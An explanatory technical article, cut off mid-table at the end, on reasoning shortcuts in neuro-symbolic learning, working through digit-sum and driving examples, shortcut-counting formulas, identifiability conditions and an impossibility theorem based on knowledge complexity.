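# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic learning: when intended concepts can be guaranteed

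## Neuro-symbolic predictors and reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic learning is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with explicit rules. In one common design, a neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a small set of named concepts, and rules that people wrote in advance turn those concepts into an output. Much of the design's appeal comes from the named concepts, because a person can inspect the ones behind a decision and an engineer can combine the trained network with new rules for another task. Both uses assume that each concept matches its name, for example that the "pedestrian" concept detects pedestrians.

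Training seldom checks that a model's concepts mean what their names say, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive and developers usually train on the final outputs alone. A model can then give the right output for every training example while using its concepts to mean something else. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) described the consensus at the time as a belief that the rules alone ensure good concepts and that any problems are artefacts of learning. Theorems now establish when this belief is justified and when it is false.

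### The two-part predictor

The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. It comes from DeepProbLog, a programming language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes the language at length. Each training example is a pair of digit images from the MNIST dataset, labeled only with their sum. One neural network classifies each image as a number from 0 to 9, and a one-line rule adds the two numbers.

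In this example, the network is the concept extractor, the pair of digits is the concept vector, the sum is the label and the rule is the knowledge. The rule gives every concept vector a label, so it defines a fixed function β, called the inference layer. For example, β(3, 5) = 8. The extractor and the inference layer together form a neuro-symbolic predictor, in which only the extractor is trained.

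The extractor does not commit to one pair of digits. For an input x it outputs a probability p(z | x) for each concept vector z, and a probabilistic predictor such as DeepProbLog obtains the probability of a label y by adding up the concept vectors that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with β(z) = y.

If the rules allow several labels for one concept vector, the formula also needs a normalising constant. Suppose the network gives the first image probability 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 2, and the second image 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 6. It treats the two images independently, so the probabilities multiply. Of the nine pairs of digits that sum to 8, only two have nonzero probability here. The pair (3, 5) has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and (2, 6) has 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The label 8 therefore has probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.

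Training uses gradient descent to raise the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples. The objective depends on the total of 0.54, not on how it is divided between (3, 5) and (2, 6), so a network that moved all of its probability to (2, 6) would do as well on this example as one that moved it all to (3, 5). The sum also takes a lot of computation, because M images have 10^M possible concept vectors. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that shares terms between vectors.

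Three other methods recur in the literature on shortcuts, and they differ in where they apply the rules. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs satisfies the rules. Developers add it, with a weight, to an ordinary training loss. In the version that predicts both concepts and labels, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum as above, but at test time the network outputs the label directly without using the rules, so an output can break them. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic. With product operators, "a or b" has the truth value a + b − ab, so the example gives 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.49 instead of 0.54, because the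 operator ignores that the two cases exclude each other. Abductive learning searches for the concept vector that agrees with the label and is closest to the network's current guess, then trains the network on that vector as if it were the truth. If the guess is (3, 5) and the label is 9, both (4, 5) and (3, 6) are one digit away, and the method must choose between them.

These differences affect speed and the path of training more than they affect shortcuts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that all four methods agree whenever the extractor assigns all its probability to one concept vector. All four therefore allow shortcuts in which the extractor assigns all its probability to the wrong concepts and these still yield the right labels.

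### Two sums and a wrong reading

The overview gives a training set of only two examples. An image of a 4 and an image of a 5 have the label 9; an image of a 3 and an image of a 2 have the label 5. The intended extractor maps each image to its own digit. Now take an extractor that maps

- images of 2 to the number 4,
- images of 3 to the number 1,
- images of 4 to the number 3,
- images of 5 to the number 6.

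This extractor reads the 4 and the 5 as 3 and 6, which sum to 9, and the 3 and the 2 as 1 and 4, which sum to 5. Both sums match their labels, even though all four digits are wrong. The training set cannot rule out this extractor because it provides only two equations in four unknowns, which have 60 solutions among the digits 0 to 9.

The shortcut produces wrong sums on other inputs. The mapping overestimates every 2 by 2 and every 5 by 1, and underestimates every 3 by 2 and every 4 by 1. These errors cancel only when a 2 is paired with a 3 or a 4 with a 5. Of the 16 ordered pairs of the four digits, the predictor gets 4 right and 12 wrong. For instance, it gives 4 as the sum of a 4 and a 3. Reusing the digit network in another program also carries over its errors. A program in *DeepProbLog* (2018) reads numbers of several digits by applying the digit network to each image in a list, multiplying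 by ten along the way. With the shortcut, it would read 25 as 46.

More data would fix this case. Adding a pair of 2s with the label 4 would force images of 2 to map to the number 2, which would also determine the mapping for 3. Then adding a 4 and a 2 with the label 6 would determine the mappings for 4 and 5. The choice of equations in the data therefore matters, as well as their number. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) show this with single examples in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. Two images of 0 with the sum 0 determine the reading of 0, but a 0 and a 1 with the sum 1 leave open which is which.

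### A pedestrian taken for a red light

In other tasks, no amount of data helps. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must choose between "stop" and "go" from a camera image. The extractor outputs three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go.

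The rule treats the two reasons for stopping alike. If the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2, and treats them as independent, "stop" has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result. An extractor that reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian, therefore leads to the correct action in every situation. Even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not reveal the error.

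Suppose an engineer installs the same extractor in an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency the vehicle may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Actual scene | Concept reported by the extractor | Action under the ordinary rule | Correct action in an emergency | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
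| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The ordinary rule gives the right action in all four rows, but under the emergency rule the ambulance drives on in both rows with a pedestrian. The new rule and all the training labels are correct, so the error comes from a concept whose meaning the first task never tested. An extractor that swaps the two concepts would also make the ambulance drive on when there is a pedestrian but no red light, and would make it stop at an empty crossing with a red light. Yang and colleagues describe a similar unnecessary stop, in which a car that confuses red lights with vehicles stops for a vehicle that is not there.

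Even if the task stays the same, the shortcut undermines the explanations and formal verification for which people choose these models. An explanation of the decision would cite a red light on a road that has none. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would apply to whatever the extractor's "pedestrian" output actually tracks. But the shortcut does no harm to a user who needs only correct actions on the original task, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview.

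### What the theory assumes about the data

Calling a concept wrong requires a true concept to compare it with. The theory therefore supposes that each input x has a true concept vector g, which the learner never observes, and that the label y comes from g through the rules. Most of the results rest on three assumptions, which the overview calls completeness, extrapolability and determinism.

Completeness means that the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Once the two digits are known, other features of the images, such as the slant of the handwriting, add no information about the sum. The assumption would fail in the driving task if the human drivers whose actions provided the labels also braked for cyclists, because no concept represents a cyclist.

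Extrapolability means that each input has exactly one true concept vector. A handwritten digit that could equally be a 1 or a 7 violates this. Marconato and colleagues use a more specific version in their 2023 paper on the driving example, in which an invertible map generates the image from the concepts and the style, so the image determines the concepts.

Determinism requires each concept vector to have exactly one label. Sums have this property, but whether the driving rule does depends on its wording. The 2023 paper writes the rule as a one-way implication, "if pedestrian or red light, then stop", which taken literally permits both actions on a clear road. The overview writes "stop if and only if", which leaves one action for each combination of concepts, as determinism requires.

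The model's inference layer must also agree with the true rules on every concept vector. Under these favourable conditions, the images are clean and the labels and rules are correct, so any shortcuts that arise cannot be due to noise or to a mistake in the knowledge.

Theorems also differ in the support and in the class of functions that the extractor can represent. The support is the set of true concept vectors that occur in training with positive probability. In the two-sum example it contains only (4, 5) and (3, 2), while in the driving example the shortcut can remain even when the support contains every combination. Some theorems allow the extractor to be any function of the whole input. Others assume a shared factorised extractor, which applies one classifier separately to each of the M parts of the input, as the digit network does with M = 2. A shared classifier must give an image of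 a 4 the same label wherever it appears, whereas an unrestricted extractor could label it 0 beside one image and 7 beside another.

### Label risk and concept risk

Risk is the expected error of a model on data from the training distribution. A neuro-symbolic predictor has a label risk, which a developer can estimate from the training data, and a concept risk, which depends on the hidden g. Researchers measure both risks in two different ways, and theorems proved for one way do not automatically hold for the other.

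Yang and colleagues use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the truth:

- label risk = −E[log p(y | x)],
- concept risk = −E[log p(g | x)].

E denotes the average over the data distribution. The concept risk uses the probability of the whole concept vector. In the earlier example, with true digits (3, 5) and natural logarithms, the label loss is −log 0.54 = 0.62 and the concept loss is −log 0.42 = 0.87. For a probabilistic predictor under the assumptions above, the concept loss is never smaller than the label loss, because the label's probability is a sum that includes the probability of the true concept vector. The concept loss can be far larger. If the extractor from the two-sum example gives each wrong digit probability 0.999 and each true digit 0.001, the label loss is about 0.002 and the concept loss is 13.8. As the 0.001 approaches zero, the label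 loss goes to zero and the concept loss to infinity.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, use zero-one loss instead, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. They work with a shared classifier and take its most probable value on each part as its prediction. If f(xⱼ) is the prediction on the j-th part, then

- label risk = the probability that β(f(x₁), …, f(x_M)) differs from y,
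- concept risk = E[(1/M) × the number of parts j with f(xⱼ) ≠ gⱼ].

This concept risk is an average over parts. For example, a classifier might swap 4 and 5 but read every other digit correctly. On pairs in which all digits are equally likely, it misreads 20% of images, so its concept risk in the sense of Wang and colleagues is 0.20. At least one digit is wrong in 36% of pairs, so its error rate on whole vectors is 0.36. The sum is wrong in only 34% of pairs, because a 4 and a 5 still add up to 9 when swapped.

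Zero-one risk cannot exceed 1, whereas log loss is unbounded, so "the concept risk tends to infinity" in one theorem and "the concept risk equals 1" in another can describe the same extractor. A small log-loss concept risk implies few mistakes, because whenever the most probable concept vector is not the true one, the true one has probability at most one half, and the log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The converse is false, since a single mistake made with complete certainty has infinite log loss.

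### Terms from learning theory

The learner has only a sample of m training examples, so it cannot compute the true label risk. Empirical risk minimisation instead chooses, from the functions that the extractor can represent, one with the smallest average label error on the sample. In the two-sum example, the intended reading and the shortcut both have zero empirical label risk, so it may return either. Practical training minimises a smooth objective instead of the error count. He and Li prove in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that a minimiser of the probabilistic or the abductive objective also minimises the zero-one label risk, so they can analyse both methods together.

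A class of extractors is realizable if at least one extractor in it has zero label risk. Such a class is rich enough for the task, but that extractor may still have the wrong concepts, because a shortcut also has zero label risk.

The guarantee is stated as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. Given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, both between 0 and 1, the task is learnable if some algorithm, for every data distribution and with enough training examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning an extractor with concept risk at most ε. The δ allows for unlucky samples, such as one consisting of two uninformative sums. In ordinary supervised learning, the training examples show what the learner will be judged on. Here they show labels but the guarantee concerns concepts, so the definition requires more than a good fit on new labels.

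The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the extractor is. One measure of flexibility is the Natarajan dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs with the following property. Each input can be assigned two different classes so that, for every way of choosing one of the two for each input, some classifier in the family makes exactly those choices. With two classes, this is the VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a bound on the error in the sample can be used to bound the error over the whole distribution.

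That step deals with the labels, but relating label risk to concept risk is a separate problem. A wrong label requires at least one wrong part, so under zero-one loss the label risk is at most M times the concept risk. In general, though, the label risk does not bound the concept risk. The two-sum example has label risk 0 and concept risk 1, and Yang and colleagues prove that, for extractors that can represent any function, no bound exists if some label in the data fits more than one concept vector. He and Li ask when an extractor that minimises label error on an ever larger sample will also minimise concept risk. In terms of the two risks, the question is for which rules, training distributions and classes of extractor a low label risk guarantees a low concept risk.

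## Concept mappings that fit every label

The simplest form of this question assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows the exact distribution of inputs and labels. It finds an extractor that maximises the expected log-likelihood of the labels, or equivalently minimises the log-loss label risk. If only the intended extractor reaches the maximum, it is identifiable, and a learner that predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. If a second extractor also reaches it, more examples from the same distribution cannot help, because both extractors already fit all of them. Marconato and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 paper on the driving example.

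### Rules that give two concept vectors one label

Under completeness, extrapolability and determinism, a predictor reaches the maximum exactly when it gives the correct label probability 1 on almost every input. This requirement constrains the extractor only through β. If a true concept vector g occurs in training and shares its label with another vector c, an extractor that outputs c whenever the truth is g, and is correct on all other inputs, still leads to the right label every time. The intended extractor is therefore not identifiable. The vector c need not occur in training. For example, the earlier misreading of a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6 would give the correct label even if no training image showed a 3 or a 6.

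If an extractor can represent any function, more than one concept mapping usually fits every label. When the label is the sum of two digits, for example, all of the 100 possible pairs except (0, 0) and (9, 9) share their sum with another pair. A rule that gave every pair its own label would avoid the problem, but each label would then identify both digits, so collecting labels would amount to annotating concepts.

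The argument fails for some restricted networks. A shared factorised extractor must read a 4 the same way in every pair, so it may not be able to make the swap the argument needs. To cover both kinds of network, Marconato and colleagues describe an extractor by how it maps concepts instead of images.

### From extractors to mappings

Fix a true concept vector g and average the extractor's output over all inputs that have it:

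α(z | g) = E[p(z | x)], averaged over inputs x whose true concept vector is g.

The extractor induces a function α, called the concept mapping. Suppose each input shows two handwritten bits. If an extractor classifies 80% of the images of (0, 1) correctly and the other 20% as (1, 0), always with certainty, then α maps (0, 1) to itself with probability 0.8 and to (1, 0) with probability 0.2. An extractor that assigns probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to these two readings on every image of (0, 1) induces the same mapping, so α does not always determine the extractor.

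A deterministic mapping sends each g to a single vector α(g) with probability 1. This probability is an average over the images of g, and an average of probabilities equals 1 only if almost all of them equal 1, so the extractor must output α(g) on almost every image of g. Each deterministic mapping therefore corresponds to one extractor on the training inputs, and the identity corresponds to the intended extractor.

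Finding shortcuts then does not require considering images. For inputs with the same true vector, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of log p(y | x) is at most the logarithm of the average of p(y | x). Both reach zero only if the label has probability 1 on almost all of those inputs. Hence an extractor is optimal on images exactly when its mapping is optimal on concepts, and a deterministic mapping is optimal when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support. Although there are infinitely many images, the number of deterministic mappings is finite. Two bits have four possible vectors, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings to check.

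### The counting formula

The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of mappings that pass this check, minus one for the identity:

number of shortcuts = |{α in A : β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}| − 1.

A is the set of deterministic mappings the network can express. The formula holds under the three assumptions about the data. It gives the same number for DeepProbLog, semantic loss, logic tensor networks and abductive learning, which all agree when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept assignment.

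Marconato and colleagues use the formula to identify four causes of shortcuts. The first is the knowledge, β, and the second is the training distribution, which affects the formula only through its support. The third is the training objective, since maximum likelihood requires β(α(g)) = β(g). The fourth is the network architecture, which determines A. Reducing the number of shortcuts requires changing at least one of these, as each known mitigation strategy does.

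Suppose the support is full, the extractor is unrestricted, and n_y concept vectors have the label y. A fitting mapping can send each of these vectors to any of the n_y vectors with that label, which gives n_y^(n_y) possibilities. The choices for different labels are independent, so the number of fitting mappings is the product of n_y^(n_y) over all labels.

### Two tasks on two bits

Let the label first be the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 0 for the equal pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for the unequal pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). A mapping fits if it sends each pair to either of the two pairs with the same label, so 2² × 2² = 16 of the 256 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut sends both equal pairs to (0, 0) and both unequal pairs to (0, 1), so the first bit of its output is always 0.

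Now let the label be the sum of the two bits. The sums 0 and 2 each come from a single vector, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the sum 1. So 1 × 2² × 1 = 4 mappings fit every label, and three of them are shortcuts. One sends both unequal pairs to (0, 1), one sends both to (1, 0), and one swaps them. The images are the same as before, but the new knowledge removes 12 shortcuts because the sum separates (0, 0) from (1, 1).

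A shared factorised extractor applies one function a to each bit, so its mapping has the form α(g₁, g₂) = (a(g₁), a(g₂)). Only four functions map one bit to one bit: the identity, the swap and the two constants. The constants give every pair the same label, so they fail in both tasks. The swap keeps equal bits equal and unequal bits unequal, so it fits exclusive-or. It fails for the sum because it maps (0, 0) to (1, 1), whose sum is 2.

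The same reasoning applies to larger tasks. With three bits, swapping 0 and 1 turns (0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1) and changes the exclusive-or from 0 to 1, so no shortcut remains. When the label is the sum of two digits, the pair (d, d) has the label 2d, so a(d) must equal d for every digit d.

| Task with full support | Fitting mappings, unrestricted extractor | Shortcuts | Fitting mappings, shared factorised extractor | Shortcuts |
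|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of two bits | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 65,536 | 65,535 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 | 0 |

The architecture greatly reduces the number of mappings that fit for digit sums, but it works only because the input comes as two separate images. In the driving task, one photograph shows both the pedestrian and the traffic light. With the three concepts green light, red light and pedestrian, two vectors mean "go" and six mean "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings fit. There is no obvious way to split the photograph that would reduce that number.

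The 2023 theorem counts all fitting mappings, including the identity, so shortcuts exist when the count is above 1. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues subtract the identity but still write that a task admits shortcuts when the count is "greater than 1". After the subtraction, the threshold should be 0. The first row of the table shows why. Exclusive-or with a shared factorised extractor has a count of exactly 1 after the subtraction, and the mapping counted is the swap, which is a shortcut.

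### Gaps in the support

Every concept vector in the support adds a condition, so leaving vectors out can raise the count of unintended mappings but never lower it. If the training data for the two-bit sum contain only unequal pairs, a shared factorised extractor has to satisfy just one equation, a(0) + a(1) = 1. Swapping 0 and 1 also satisfies it, so the count rises from 0 to 1.

Marconato and colleagues built a larger example for their experiments in 2023. They kept 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The even pairs provide four equations, from the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Adding a number t to the readings of 0, 2 and 4 and subtracting it from those of 6 and 8 leaves all four sums unchanged. The readings remain between 0 and 9 for t = 0 to 5, which gives six solutions. The odd digits also have six, so 36 mappings fit and 35 of them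 are shortcuts, even though the extractor reads each digit separately. (The paper's appendix counts seven solutions for each half, and so 49 in all, but t = 6 would read a 4 as a 10.)

The formula also counts mappings that are correct on the whole support and wrong outside it. If the exclusive-or data lacks (1, 1), an unrestricted extractor may map that vector to any of the four vectors, so the number of fitting mappings rises from 16 to 2³ × 4 = 32. One of the new shortcuts is correct on every training image and wrong only on (1, 1). It matters to a developer only if the model will ever receive an input with two 1s.

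### Extractors that hedge

A shortcut can also be non-deterministic, meaning that the extractor divides its probability among several concept vectors that all have the correct label. In exclusive-or, it might give (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability one half each whenever the bits differ. Both vectors have the label 1, so the label still has probability 1.

With a probabilistic inference layer, any mixture of fitting mappings is also optimal, because the label's probability is a sum of concept probabilities. A task with one deterministic shortcut therefore has infinitely many non-deterministic ones, at least if the extractor can express the mixtures. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse, that every optimal mapping is a mixture of deterministic mappings that fit, assuming extrapolability and determinism.

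DeepProbLog cannot express all of these mixtures on a single image, because it predicts the concepts independently. If it gives each bit probability one half of being 1, all four vectors have probability 0.25 and the label 1 has probability only 0.5. But it can classify half of the images of (0, 1) as (0, 1) and the other half as (1, 0), each with probability 1, and the averages in α are again one half. In the driving task, the extractor can mix concept vectors even on a single image while predicting the concepts independently. If it assigns probability 1 to a pedestrian, "stop" has probability 1 whatever probability it gives the red light.

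In logic tensor networks, by contrast, mixing two optimal concept vectors can give a result that is not optimal. Marconato and colleagues take the rule "a or b" and mix the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which satisfies it fully. In an even mixture, a and b both have the truth value 0.5, and the product operators give the rule a value of only 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. So although the four methods share their deterministic shortcuts, a non-deterministic shortcut for one method may not be a shortcut for another.

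When concepts do not determine the label, the mixtures become harder to control. Suppose a concept vector g permits two labels, which occur equally often, while c permits only the first and c′ only the second. An extractor that replaces g with an even mixture of c and c′ reproduces the label distribution exactly. Neither c nor c′ would do so alone, so one could not find this shortcut from a list of deterministic ones.

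### When a zero count guarantees the concepts

For a probabilistic inference layer under the three assumptions, a task with no deterministic shortcut has no non-deterministic one either. At maximum likelihood the correct label has probability 1, so every concept vector the extractor gives positive probability must have that label. Choosing one such vector for each true vector g gives a deterministic mapping that fits every label. If the identity is the only such mapping, g must be the only choice, so the extractor puts all its probability on g.

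For a shared factorised extractor, the argument involves choosing one value for each digit instead of one vector for each pair. This works if the images of the two digits vary independently and the network can express the resulting mapping. For example, a contrived class containing only the intended extractor and the half-and-half one for exclusive-or would have a non-deterministic shortcut but no deterministic one.

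Other inference layers need a further condition. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call it extremality. Take two concept vectors c and c′ that lead to different labels, and an extractor that gives c probability λ and c′ probability 1 − λ, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Write β(·)_y for the probability that the layer gives to the label y. Extremality requires

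max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y).

Under this condition, an extractor that splits its probability between vectors with different labels must lose some certainty about the label. Digit addition with a probabilistic layer satisfies it. If the extractor assigns probability 0.7 to (0, 1) and 0.3 to (0, 2), the layer assigns probability 0.7 to the sum 1 and 0.3 to the sum 2. Assigning probability 1 to either vector would give its sum probability 1.

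The inequality has to be strict, as it is in the overview. The first version of the paper by Bortolotti and colleagues has "at most" instead of "less than", which allows an inference layer that takes the most probable concept vector and returns its label with certainty. With that layer, an extractor could give the true vector a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3 without reducing the likelihood, and a count of deterministic mappings would not include it.

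If the count is zero and the three assumptions about the data hold, then by their theorem every predictor that satisfies extremality and attains maximum likelihood has the correct concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove this for a wider family of models, which includes models with fixed rules as a special case and some that also learn the inference layer. According to the overview, extremality holds for probabilistic predictors such as DeepProbLog, for semantic loss, and for logic tensor networks that use standard fuzzy "and" and "or" operators (t-norms and t-conorms). The overview does not list abductive learning among these.

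How useful the theorem is depends on the set A. Bortolotti and colleagues let the extractor represent any function. With fixed rules, the count is then zero only if the support is full and every label has a single concept vector. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem using only the mappings that the network can express. This version covers the sum of two digits, for which a shared factorised extractor has no shortcuts. Software can compute the count for tasks too large to work out by hand.

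### Finite samples and imperfect training

The theorem concerns exact optima on the full distribution. It does not bound the concept risk when the label risk is small but positive, or give the number of examples a learner needs. The two risks can be far apart. Suppose that, in the two-bit sum, the bits differ in 99% of pairs and are equal in 1%, split evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1). All four vectors occur, so a shared factorised extractor has no shortcuts and the theorem applies. But an extractor that swaps 0 and 1 predicts 99% of the sums correctly while getting every bit wrong.

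A finite sample may contain no evidence against the swap. The chance that 100 pairs include no equal pair is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case both extractors fit the sample perfectly. With 500 pairs the chance falls below 1%. The formula gives zero for both sample sizes because it depends only on which vectors can occur, not on how often they do.

Gradient descent can settle on the wrong extractor even with unlimited data. An extractor that gives the swapped value of each bit probability 0.99 has a label loss of about 0.11 and a concept loss of about 9.2. If training changes this extractor gradually, it must at some point before reaching the intended reading give images of 0 and images of 1 the same average probability of being a 1. At that point, if the images vary independently, the average probability of the sum 1 for two unequal bits is at most one half, and the label loss is at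 least 0.68. The loss would have to rise from 0.11 to at least 0.68 before it could fall to zero, so gradient descent that starts near the swap and takes small steps stays there.

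## Knowledge complexity and the impossibility theorem

The counting formula gives the number of shortcuts in a task, but not the size of the error each one causes. In a 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Yang and colleagues measured that error and related it to how much a label reveals about the concepts behind it. They used these two quantities to derive an impossibility theorem, which gives a condition under which label risk places no limit on concept risk.

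### Shortcut risk

The shortcut risk of an extractor is its concept risk minus its label risk, with both in log loss:

shortcut risk = −E[log p(g | x)] + E[log p(y | x)].

For a probabilistic predictor with deterministic rules, the two losses on a single input combine into a shortcut risk of −log [p(g | x) / p(y | x)]. The fraction is the share of the label's probability that comes from the true concept vector. In the earlier example with images of a 3 and a 5, the share is 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78, so the shortcut risk is −log 0.78 = 0.25. The risk would be 0 if the predictor had assigned no probability to the pair (2, 6). Since the share never exceeds 1, the shortcut risk is never negative.

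The shortcut risk can be low even when the concepts are bad, because the label predictions may be just as bad. Suppose an extractor gives each of the 100 digit pairs probability 0.01 whatever the images show. On two images of 0, only the pair (0, 0) gives the correct sum, so the concept loss and the label loss are both log 100 ≈ 4.6, and the shortcut risk, their difference, is 0. The shortcut risk is informative mainly when the label risk is close to zero, because it then almost equals the concept risk.

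Yang and colleagues subtract the label loss on the training sample in their definition, whereas Marconato and colleagues use the expected label loss in their overview. For a fixed extractor, the two versions agree on average, although the first can be negative on an unusually hard sample. The second is simpler for the theorem, which concerns the whole distribution.

### What a label rules out

Let V be the number of possible concept vectors, and let n_y again be the number of them that have the label y. A learner who sees the label y can rule out V − n_y vectors. The knowledge complexity D is the average of this number over the labels in the data:

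D = E[V − n_y] = V − E[n_y].

Knowledge complexity measures how informative the labels are, not how complicated the rules are, so a very simple rule can have the highest possible value. Knowledge complexity depends on both the data and the rules. In digit addition, the label 0 rules out 99 of the 100 digit pairs and the label 1 rules out 98, so a data set in which every sum is 0 has a higher knowledge complexity than one in which every sum is 1.

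Yang and colleagues show how the rules matter by comparing "or" with exclusive-or on two bits. Exclusive-or rules out more pairs on average when the four pairs are equally likely, although "or" rules out more when the label is 0. "Or" gives the label 0 in a quarter of cases, which leaves only (0, 0) and rules out three pairs, and the label 1 in the rest, which rules out only one. Its knowledge complexity is therefore 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Both labels of exclusive-or rule out two pairs, so its knowledge complexity is 2.

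A developer can estimate D without concept annotations by averaging V − n_y over the labels in the training set. Yang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from m examples is within (V − 1)√(ln(2/δ) / 2m) of the true value. With V = 100, 30,000 digit pairs and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.78.

Every label in the data is compatible with at least the true concept vector, so n_y is at least 1 and D is at most V − 1. D equals V − 1 exactly when every label with positive probability has only one compatible vector. The overview states this bound as a strict inequality, which is wrong because some tasks reach it. If the inequality were strict, every task would satisfy the condition of the impossibility theorem.

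### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the extractor can represent any function from inputs to probability distributions over concept vectors. If D < V − 1, then some extractors have label risk 0 and arbitrarily large concept risk. The proof relies on the three assumptions about the data and has five steps.

1. The condition D < V − 1 means that E[n_y] > 1. An average above 1 requires some label y₀ that occurs with positive probability q and has at least two compatible concept vectors.
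2. For each true vector g with the label y₀, choose a different vector c that also has the label y₀.
3. Take the extractor that gives c probability 1 − ε and g probability ε on every input whose true vector g has the label y₀. On all other inputs it gives the true vector probability 1. The class contains this extractor because it contains every function.
4. Both c and g lead to y₀, so the correct label receives probability (1 − ε) + ε = 1. The label risk is exactly 0 for every ε.
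5. The concept loss is log(1/ε) on a share q of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so the concept risk is q log(1/ε). It grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

For example, an extractor for exclusive-or on uniform bits could swap (0, 1) and (1, 0) in this way. The bits differ in half of the pairs, so q = 0.5. With ε = 0.001 the concept risk is 0.5 × 6.9 = 3.5, and with ε = 0.000001 it is 6.9. The label risk is 0 in both cases.

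An extractor that cannot express this mixture on a single image can still put all its probability on the wrong pair. This is the case ε = 0, where the concept risk is infinite. The same choice works for logic tensor networks.

In their short appendix proof, Yang and colleagues conclude that some extractor predicts the wrong concepts on all inputs while agreeing with the rules, which is more than the condition allows. In digit addition, for example, two images of 0 have the label 0, and any extractor that gets this label right must classify both digits correctly. An extractor with perfect labels can predict the wrong concepts only on inputs whose label has two or more compatible concept vectors. The theorem still holds, because one such label with positive probability is enough. The overview's commentary contains a similar error, since D < V − 1 implies that some label has several concept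 vectors, not that every label does.

The second step uses the same swap as the earlier identifiability argument. The theorem adds the size of the resulting error in log loss.

### Four tasks

In their statistical analysis of the driving task, Marconato and colleagues let "go" require a green light as well as no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight concept vectors then means "go" and seven mean "stop". A "go" label rules out seven vectors and a "stop" label rules out one. If p is the share of "go" labels, then

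D = 7p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 6p.

The threshold is V − 1 = 7, so the theorem applies whenever the data contain any "stop" labels.

The knowledge complexity depends on whether the rule is "if and only if" or one-way. Under the earlier "if and only if" rule, two vectors mean "go" and six mean "stop", so the knowledge complexity is 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p. This is at most 6, which is below the threshold. Under the one-way rule of the 2023 paper, a "stop" label rules out no vectors, so the knowledge complexity is 6p.

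Exclusive-or has four concept vectors, and each label is consistent with two of them. So its knowledge complexity is 2 for any distribution of the bits, which is below the threshold of 3.

If the label is 2g₁ + g₂ instead, the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every label rules out the other three pairs, so D = 3. This equals the threshold, and the theorem does not apply.

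For the sum of two uniform digits, the number of compatible pairs rises from 1 for the sum 0 to 10 for the sum 9, and falls back to 1 for the sum 18. A sum with n compatible pairs occurs with probability n/100, so the average number of compatible pairs is the sum of the squares divided by 100:

E[n_y] = [2 × (1² + 2² + … + 9²) + 10²] / 100 = (570 + 100) / 100 = 6.7.

The knowledge complexity is therefore 100 − 6.7 = 93.3, against a threshold of 99.

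| Task | Concept vectors | Average number compatible with the label | Knowledge complexity | Threshold | Largest share of inputs misread with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, where "go" requires a green light | 8 | 7 − 6p | 1 + 6p | 7 | 1 − p |
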